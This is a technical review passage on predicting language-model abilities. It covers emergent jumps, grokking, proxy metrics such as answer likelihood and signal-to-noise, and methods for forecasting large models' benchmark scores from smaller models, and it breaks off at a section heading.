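The 500 puzzles were versions of the sparse parity problem, which Barak, Edelman and colleagues had used in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) to study sudden learning within a single training run. In one version, a network sees 50 random bits and must say whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. It isn't told which three, and there are 19,600 possible combinations. A network that has found two of the three bits still gets only half the answers right, which is no better than guessing.

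For most of the networks tested, error stayed near 50% for a long time and then quickly fell to zero. The loss was flat too, so a smoother score would not have helped. None of a million trials succeeded almost immediately, as some would have if the network had been searching at random until it got lucky.

Barak and colleagues argue that the network was making steady progress all along. Each training step adjusts the network's weights, and on average the adjustments for the three relevant bits differ slightly from those for the other 47. The difference is too small at first to affect the answers, but it accumulates. They prove that an idealised network spends almost all of the time before success with an error rate of at least 49%, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as the number of bits grows.

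To make the progress visible, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew throughout the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on pure noise. An advantage of this measure is that someone could compute it during training without knowing which bits mattered. But they chose it because they had a theory of this particular problem, and they describe their setting as heavily idealised. A large language model learns many things at once, so the largest weight change would be little help in tracking any one of them.

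In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found more specific measures by working out how a small network did addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the test pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

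By examining the trained network, they found that it represents each number as a position on a circle and adds numbers by rotation. For inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

in which w is a frequency. The network uses five main frequencies. Each wave peaks at the correct answer, so there they reinforce one another, and at other answers they tend to cancel out.

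This gave Nanda and colleagues two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after they delete all but the five frequencies, which shows how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss after they delete only those five, which shows how much the network depends on them. Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped.

These measures revealed three phases. The network first memorised the training examples, then built the rotation method while still holding the memorised answers, and finally lost them because training penalised large weights. Test accuracy jumped in the last phase, after the general method had formed. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), accuracy did not rise sooner because the memorised solution acted as noise that drowned out the general one.

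However, nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump in that first run, because both depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that researchers usually work out a mechanism in a finished model, derive a measure from it and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. The modular addition network also had only one layer and was trained on only one task.

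### Sudden changes in language models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looks for such mechanisms in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens influence each prediction. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the correct number was very low until it rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000.

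Several attention patterns changed in the same interval. Some began to pick out the previous token, and others the token to copy. The researchers then took attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the one just before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 attention heads (the components that compute them) gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance. This is strong evidence that the change in attention caused the jump. However, the test could not have warned of the jump, because it used patterns from a model that already had the ability. Nanda and colleagues' measures have the same defect.

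In another experiment, the researchers designed the task, so they knew the right attention pattern. A one-layer network learned the task in a series of plateaus and sudden drops in loss. When they biased its attention toward the right pattern, it learned smoothly and almost at once. This suggests that the slow part was learning which tokens to attend to.

All of these studies begin with a known ability. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, wanted to find sudden changes without deciding beforehand what to look for. They reasoned that many S-shaped curves with different timing add up to a smooth one, so they tracked the loss on each token separately and divided each change in that loss among different directions of movement in the network's weights. They then grouped tokens whose losses fell at the same time along the same direction.

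They tried this on a 9-million-parameter network that learned to add three-digit numbers. This requires carrying, as when 7 + 5 puts a 1 in the next column. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. Only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% when the team also split the loss by direction. About a third of the groups based on the split loss showed a breakthrough after average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

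In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of tokens that matched points of grammar. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Loss on these tokens looked smooth until the team split it by direction.

So the researchers did not have to name carrying in advance, but they had to wait until the run ended, because the method uses checkpoints from all of training to choose its directions and group the tokens. People then have to work out what each group means. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, which Kangaslahti and colleagues give as the main obstacles to using it on larger models.

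### Jumps that depend on the random seed

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Researchers who plot ability against model size usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds and found that a jump in such a plot can be partly due to chance.

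For one task, the researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network per size would see a sudden jump if a network from the failing cluster was followed by one from the successful cluster at the next size. With a different seed, they might see a smooth trend.

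The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so a strict pass mark does not explain them. Networks with a single layer failed at every width. Successful networks appeared abruptly once there was enough depth, well before most seeds succeeded. A minimum size therefore seems to exist, but it can be much smaller than the size at which a single run is likely to show the ability.

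Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and replaced the weights in the last part of the network with random ones. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and trained each copy further. The results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters depended on the mixture:

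- With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero.
- With 10%, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, every copy scored around chance or better.

A score near zero is worse than guessing and means the model failed to give a valid option. Much of this jump therefore comes from learning the test's format, which is less interesting than learning the subject matter. The split remained when the team measured loss on the answers, but pretraining loss across the 80 copies formed a single smooth cluster. Two models can therefore have nearly the same pretraining loss when only one can do the task.

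This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss get equal scores. The findings may be compatible, because Zhao and colleagues reset the last part of each copy and then trained it too little to recover its full MMLU ability, whereas Du and colleagues tested models during and after ordinary pretraining. Model size also mattered, as all 80 copies of a larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored around chance or better with 10% MMLU questions.

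Developers can also use random variation between training runs to get an early warning. If one small model in ten learns an ability, a single run will probably miss it, but ten runs will probably produce it at least once. The developer has to know which ability to test for, and the method can't help if the small models are below the minimum size for learning it. Nobody has shown that the method works for the largest models, but it requires only small additional training runs.

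## Which proxy to measure for a given task

A developer who knows which ability to test for can choose from several measures that fall between pretraining loss and the test score. Most of them use the probability that a model gives to a good answer, which makes them more specific to the task than loss and usually smoother than the score.

### How a multiple-choice answer gets its score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, broke the scoring of a multiple-choice question into stages:

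1. The scorer takes the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Exponentiating it gives the answer's probability. This is often small, because the model could continue the text in many ways that match none of the options.
3. Dividing by the combined probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share.
4. The model gets a point if the right answer has the largest share.

Here is an invented question with two options, at three checkpoints of one model:

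| Checkpoint | Probability of right answer | Probability of wrong answer | Log-probability of right answer | Right answer's share | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −3.91 | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −3.22 | 44% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −2.81 | 55% | 1 |

The likelihood of the right answer improves at each step, but accuracy changes only at the last. If the wrong answer's probability had reached 0.07 at the third checkpoint, the right answer's log-probability would still be −2.81, but its share of the two answers' combined probability would be 46% and the model would get no point. A developer who could perfectly forecast the right answer's probability still could not tell from it alone whether the model would get the point.

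To see how much each stage matters, Schaeffer's team tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely each measure tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. Exponentiating it didn't change the rank correlation, because the values stay in the same order. When the team divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of questions stayed above 0.75, and accuracy did even worse.

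Much of the predictability is therefore lost at stage 3, when the wrong options enter the calculation, before any answer is marked right or wrong. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the wrong options, and it tracked compute no better than the share of correct answers did. This limits the earlier argument that a continuous score removes the unpredictability, because such a score may remove a jump and still be hard to forecast.

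The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The measures were in the expected order in 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

A developer still has to account for the wrong options after averaging over many questions to reduce noise, because their average probability gives little indication of whether one of them has a higher probability than the right answer on a particular question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option separately, though whether this would work is an open question. They found, as Xia and colleagues had, that right and wrong options tended to gain probability together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

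### Choosing training data with small models

These results seem to favour the plain probability of the right answer, but a measure can follow compute closely and still predict poorly which of two models will score higher. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* on the choice of training dataset, which every developer has to make.

The researchers trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each. They ranked the datasets by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked whether the small models put each pair of datasets in the same order. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the orders match, and guessing would give 50%.

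Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. Each took about 2% of the compute of a large model, because the team kept the amount of text per parameter fixed. That accuracy is useful for so little compute, though it leaves about 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order. Eight methods of fitting curves across several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

The compute needed for a usable ranking differed greatly between benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, models with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute were enough. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no test that the Olmo team dropped, only checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves did much better than guessing.

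Magnusson and colleagues also tried likelihood measures on the small models while keeping accuracy as the target. For most small sizes, the probability of the right answer predicted the ranking at least as well as any other measure. So did the total probability of all the answer options, which is odd because that total doesn't show whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that it reflects how much the model has read about the subject, which may be most of what distinguishes datasets at this size.

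Within a factor of ten of the target compute, both measures tended to lose this advantage to accuracy and to measures that penalize probability placed on wrong options. The plain probability of the right answer sometimes became a worse guide as the models grew. So a developer should probably start with likelihood and switch to accuracy once models are well above chance.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in models trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. The researchers judged a measure by whether it rose steadily during training, separated good models from chance and kept models in a stable order. The probability of the right answer won 93% of its comparisons with other measures among models with 2 billion parameters, but only 63% among models with 7 to 9 billion. The second figure comes from just three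 models, and the criteria don't include whether a measure picks the better model in the end, since nobody knows the true ranking.

The format of the question matters too. Small models often can't handle lettered options, so testers show them only the question and compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models in two reasonable ways, one using accuracy without showing the options and the other using answer probability with lettered options. The two methods also averaged the results differently. The two rankings ordered 12 of the 15 pairs differently, and the dataset that came first in one came last in the other.

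### Signal and noise

DataDecide's most predictable benchmarks either had scores that varied little between repeated training runs or gave widely different scores to models trained on different datasets. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) combines these two properties into a signal-to-noise ratio that a developer can calculate for any benchmark. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by their average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average.

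Suppose a group of models scores between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints. The signal is 0.18 (6/33), the noise is 0.015 (0.5/33) and the ratio is 12. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the ratio would be 2, and the models' ranking would depend heavily on which checkpoint each developer tested. Scores often vary between checkpoints. For example, the ARC-Challenge score of one model with a billion parameters varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints.

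Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone had little relation to it. Larger tests don't always have higher ratios. Just 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full set of 57, and ranked datasets more reliably. Some of the noisy subjects also had many mislabeled questions.

Changing the measure usually helped more than changing the questions. Heineman and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, the form of correct-answer likelihood that the Olmo team used:

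| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
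| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |

The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and the decision accuracies are for predicting their order from models with 150 million. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that bits per byte generally gives smoother trends than accuracy.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Heineman's team define decision accuracy with the same measure at both sizes. It shows only that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. DataDecide tested the harder problem of predicting the larger models' task success. On HumanEval and MBPP, using likelihood as the proxy raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80%. On two maths benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance, and it rose above 80% only when the researchers changed the target to likelihood as well. One possible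 reason is that models with a billion parameters solve so few maths problems that their ranking by accuracy is mostly noise.

A benchmark's ratio also changes as models grow. On a 500-question version of Minerva MATH, it rose from 0.9 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 for those with 7 billion. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, it fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion to 2.0 at 32 billion. Developers therefore have to recalculate the ratio at each scale.

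### Is one checkpoint really better than another?

When a score rises from 50% to 53%, the change may come from luck in the model's answers or in the choice of questions. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training curve shows only luck in the answers, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. Another equally good set of questions might have favoured the earlier checkpoint.

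The remedy is to compare the checkpoints question by question. Let N be the number of questions, d the share that exactly one checkpoint gets right, and Δ the difference in accuracy. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{N}}$$

Suppose that on 500 questions the old checkpoint gets 250 right and the new one gets 266. Only the new checkpoint is right on 28 questions, and only the old one is right on 12, so d is 0.08 and Δ is 0.032. The gain is about 2.5 times the standard error of 1.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the developer had treated the scores as coming from two separate tests, the standard error would have been 3.2 points and the same gain would have looked like noise.

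Averaging removes much of the luck in a model's answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, a difference between two models must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the tester compares only their overall scores. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A developer following a training run can instead average over neighbouring checkpoints. When Wang compared two runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, averaging each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

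Neither step accounts for random variation between training runs. For some recipes in DataDecide, runs that differed only in their random seed had scores with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. A paired test can establish that one trained model is better than another, but attributing the difference to its data or design requires repeated runs, which few developers can afford at full size. Heineman's team found that benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise between seeds, so checkpoint noise, which can be measured within a single run, can help identify the benchmarks where small differences need more caution.

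### When the model has to write its own answer

Maths and programming tasks usually have no list of answer options. The developer can still measure the likelihood of a reference answer, but a bare number or a very short solution may look unlike anything in a small model's training text. Two recent methods use longer worked solutions instead.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy called rBridge. A strong model first writes out its reasoning for each question. The developer then runs the small model over that text and records its loss on each token, without asking it to write anything. Finally, the developer weights each token's loss by how confident the strong model was in that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the small model's probability for a token doubles, its ordinary loss on that token falls by 0.69, but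 with a weight of 0.2 the weighted loss falls by only 0.14.

The weights are meant to emphasize the steps that matter and play down the formatting. This hypothesis is not obviously true, since a strong model can also assign very high probability to formatting tokens such as a closing bracket.

In the main test, Koh's team followed a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model as they trained on the same data. They measured how well each proxy on the small model tracked the large model's scores on six benchmarks. The average R² (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.30 for the small model's own score, 0.49 for the likelihood of the benchmark's reference answer and 0.87 for rBridge. The likelihood of the strong model's reasoning, without any weights, also reached 0.87, so nearly all the gain came from the choice of text.

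This test is also fairly easy to pass. Both models improved as they trained, and the team compared them after equal amounts of text, so any measure that changes smoothly during training would do well. Ranking datasets is a better test. On DataDecide's 25 datasets and two multiple-choice benchmarks, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with models of under 100 million parameters. The best of five other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

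Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also run a model over expert solutions, but they record more than the loss. At each token they calculate ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices, where it ranks, and how spread out the model's probabilities are. They combine each statistic with one of eight sets of weights, which stress rare tokens, for example, or those where the model is uncertain. Each of the 80 resulting proxies is a weighted average

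$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where m is the statistic and w the weight at token t. Suppose that a model's first choice matches the expert on a common word with weight 0.2 and misses a technical term with weight 0.8. It scores 0.2, where an unweighted average would give 0.5. The method needs only the expert's text, so the expert can be a person or a model whose probabilities are private.

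They tested it on 18 reasoning models from six families, using six hard benchmarks in maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose or fitted each proxy on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two:

| Measure | Average rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| One chosen proxy | 0.54 |
| Three proxies combined | 0.78 |
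| All 80 proxies combined | 0.81 |

The combined proxies' score of 0.81 is not directly comparable with the results for loss and rBridge, because only the combined proxies were fitted using real scores on the other four benchmarks. Comparing the single proxy's 0.54 with 0.36 is fairer, although the single proxy also benefited from selection. Still, developers often have scores on some tasks and want to rank models on another that is too expensive to run, and 0.81 is a strong result for that purpose.

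Patel and colleagues also ranked DataDecide's datasets. Their best proxy reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Ranking by small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute than the proxy to match that accuracy. But they picked the proxy out of 80 after seeing the results, so its accuracy is probably overstated. They then used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of a single Olmo model to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when they predicted from loss and 5.5 when they predicted from compute, although their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks.

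Both of these last tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that the method can choose training data for free-form reasoning. The best proxy also differed by task, emphasizing rare tokens for ranking reasoning models and common tokens for ranking datasets.

### Tasks without a reference answer

All of these measures require someone to write a good answer first, which is a problem for tasks that have many good answers. Two excellent translations of a paragraph may share few phrases, and a model that would write one of them may give the other a low probability. A model could also give an expert's solution a low probability because it would solve the problem by a better method. Patel's team have not tested their proxies on translation, open-ended writing or tasks with very long inputs.

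They have not tested these proxies on agents either, where the proxies have a more fundamental problem. At each step of an expert's recorded solution, the model is given the expert's earlier steps, which are presumably all sensible, so these proxies can't measure recovery from errors any better than correct-answer likelihood can.

For an unsolved research problem, nobody has a solution to run the model over. Patel's team suggest that experts working with AI could write reasoning for fields such as drug discovery and theorem proving, but they can only do this for problems they can already solve. If a program can check a proposed answer, as with a formal proof, a developer can count successes over many attempts, as PassUntil does. Otherwise, people have to judge each attempt, which is slow and gives no early signal while models still fail.

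## Forecasting a large model's task scores from smaller models

Developers want to know what a large model will score before they commit months of computing to it. They cannot measure a proxy on a model that does not exist yet, so their only evidence comes from smaller models.

### Loss first, then the score

The usual forecast takes two steps. The developer first trains a set of small models and fits the Hoffmann formula to their losses. The fitted formula predicts the large model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D. Some developers use compute alone in this step, but compute doesn't distinguish a large model with a short training run from a small model with a long one. In the second step, the developer plots the small models' scores against their losses and fits an S-shaped curve:

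$$\text{Accuracy}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here b is the score a model gets by guessing, a is the most it can gain above b, L₀ is the loss at which it has made half of that gain, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The loss can be pretraining loss or the loss on the test's correct answers, which is the negative log of their likelihood.

Suppose that a test with four options follows the curve

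$$\text{Accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1+e^{10(L-1)}}$$

A model with a loss of 1 scores 62.5%. If the developer predicts a loss of 1 but the model ends up at 1.05, it scores 53.3%, about 9 points lower than forecast. At a predicted loss of 1.3, where the curve is nearly flat, the same 0.05 error lowers the score by about 1.4 points.

That flatness becomes a problem when all the small models have losses of 1.3 or more, because their scores say little about where the rise will come. Compare the curve above with one whose midpoint is 0.925 and whose steepness is 8:

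| Loss | Accuracy (midpoint 1, steepness 10) | Accuracy (midpoint 0.925, steepness 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| 1.4 | 26.3% | 26.6% |
| 1.3 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.9 | 79.8% | 66.2% |

In the first three rows, the curves differ by at most 0.3 points. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points at these scores, so the developer couldn't use it to determine which curve is right. But at a loss of 0.9, their forecasts differ by nearly 14 points.

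The ceiling is just as hard to estimate from weak models. When L is well above L₀, the formula is approximately

$$b + a\,e^{kL_0}\,e^{-kL}$$

The small models' scores then depend on a and L₀ only through the product $a\,e^{kL_0}$, so a curve with a high ceiling and a late rise fits them as well as one with a low ceiling and an early rise.

### Forecasts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Olmo 2

OpenAI published an early forecast of task success with GPT-4 in 2023. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it fitted a power law to models with a thousandth of the compute and used it to predict GPT-4's mean log pass rate on HumanEval. This measure averages the log of the success rate over problems, so it gives hard problems more weight than the average pass rate that most people quote. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but its mean log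 pass rate corresponds to 9.5%. OpenAI also noted that success on individual problems did not always rise with scale, even though the average did.

Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024, predicting the loss on correct answers from compute and then accuracy from that loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that this forecast covered only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge. They wanted to cover more, using less compute.

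Their "ladder" was 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each size was trained separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two Olmo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the targets' combined compute, and the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as its largest run. To help set the upper limit on predicted accuracy, the team added an artificial data point with 100% accuracy at zero loss.

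Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the average forecast error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the eight, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points. The table gives relative errors for the smaller target, so forecasting 42% for a model that gets 40%, for example, is an error of 5%. It also includes Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, which the team left out of the eight because its results were noisy.

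| Benchmark | Error in the loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| ARC-Easy (simpler science questions) | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

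The errors in the two steps added up on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled on Winogrande, so a fairly close forecast can be due to luck. The average error in the predicted loss over the eight benchmarks was 5.2%. For a loss near 1, that is about 0.05, the figure used in the example above.

The harder of the two ARC tests had the larger error, but difficulty can't fully explain this, since many of MMLU's questions are harder still. Bhagia and colleagues found that the error in the second step tended to be larger when a small model's loss on the benchmark varied more over its last ten checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.82. This is useful because a developer can measure this variation before training the large model.

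The good result on MMLU applies only to the format without lettered options, which suits small models. With lettered options, models score near chance until they have several billion parameters, so a developer whose ladder stops at 1.3 billion has few useful scores to fit.

The choice of loss also greatly affected the error. Using loss on general web text as the intermediate step cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% but raised the error on MMLU for the larger target from 0.7% to 5.0%. The team also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, which should help because accuracy depends on them, but the error on MMLU for the smaller target was 18%. No loss was best on every benchmark, and a developer with a new benchmark would not know which to trust until the large model existed.

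### Predicting the score directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues leave out the loss. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fit

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where C is training compute and Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives zero. The curve has the same form as the one for PassUntil, with compute in place of parameters. Suppose that α is 0.2 and a model scores 10%. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies −ln Q by 0.63, and the score goes to 23%, 40%, 56% and 69%.

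They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K's maths word problems. The benchmarks included programming and free-form maths, whereas the ladder study had used only multiple-choice questions.

On the same models, this formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger error to the second step, which magnifies any error in the predicted loss. The calculation at L = 1 shows how large this effect can be.

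However, Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to predict accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, in a single step, and missed by more than 30 points on average. The two teams used different formulas, and Bhagia and colleagues forecast much further, to models with up to 200 times the compute of the fitted runs, compared with 6.7 times in the other study. The direct method therefore looks better for short extrapolations, but the evidence for long ones is much weaker.

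Krajewski and colleagues also extended their formula to other ratios of tokens to parameters by giving each its own term:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. Unlike the formula for loss, this one has no irreducible term, because it assumes that a perfect model would answer every question correctly. Mislabelled questions break that assumption, so there is also a version with a lower ceiling.

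All of these fits need small models that already do better than guessing. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the compute formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they found that forecasts became reliable only above a compute threshold that differed between benchmarks. For a safety team, an ability that none of its models has yet shown is more worrying.

### Tasks on which every small model still guesses

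Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from models that are still at chance. Finetuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the task, makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, in a weaker model. More examples move that point further. The method works backwards from this:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model at a range of pretraining losses.
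2. Finetune copies of each on different numbers of examples, D.
3. For each D, describe the scores by a flat line that bends upward at some loss E.
4. Fit a formula for how the bend moves with the number of examples.
5. Extrapolate down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains, which gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without finetuning.

The formulas for steps 3 and 4 are

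$$\text{score} = B + A\max(E - L,\,0), \qquad E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

and in practice the team fits them together. L is again pretraining loss, and the bend is a loss threshold of the kind that Du and colleagues reported.

Snell and colleagues ran the test on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where the bend actually was. They did this for four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense, and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, which was the researchers' criterion for success.

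That criterion is generous. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, increasing a model's size from 3 billion to 13 billion parameters lowers its loss by about 0.1 when it is trained on a trillion tokens. A forecast that counts as a success could therefore predict the ability in the wrong one of these models, though many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

To test how early the method works, the team removed the most capable checkpoints from the fit. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method could predict an ability that needed about four times as much compute as the best remaining checkpoint. On the other two tests, it could predict one that needed about twice as much. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but for a task on which the smaller models already had some success.

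Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Using their method, they predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

Finetuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Snell and colleagues also don't know why finetuning shifts the bend. The method requires training examples, so to forecast a dangerous ability, a safety team would have to write examples of the task and then train its own models to do it.

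### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict how task scores change during training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called NeuNeu on 144 training runs from DataDecide, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts a run's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

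Given the first 20% of training runs it had not seen, the forecasting model predicted scores for the remaining 80% with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that convert loss into a score. The curves had the advantage of using the true future loss instead of a prediction, but the disadvantage that a single curve per task had to fit models trained on many different datasets.

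NeuNeu was trained only on data from standard transformers (the usual design for language models) with up to 1 billion parameters, but it also predicted scores better than the curves for Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and for a model with a different network design. When the researchers left 13 tasks out of its training, it predicted scores on those tasks better than curves fitted to them directly.

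NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain 80% of the true scores and contained 77.6%, so a developer could place a fair amount of trust in them. When given the first fifth of two runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves.

A version of NeuNeu given only past scores, and no losses, achieved about 90% of the full version's improvement over the S-shaped curves. Adding the average loss did not help, but adding the token-by-token probabilities provided the other 10%. So if a developer already has a run's early scores, the average loss may add little to a forecast of its later ones, although the spread of losses across tokens is still useful.

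The developer has to complete a fifth of the run before using NeuNeu. It can therefore help the developer decide whether to stop or continue a run, but it can't forecast the scores of a model that nobody has started to train. Hu, Pan and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, where the model chooses among given answers.

### How often a simple curve fits

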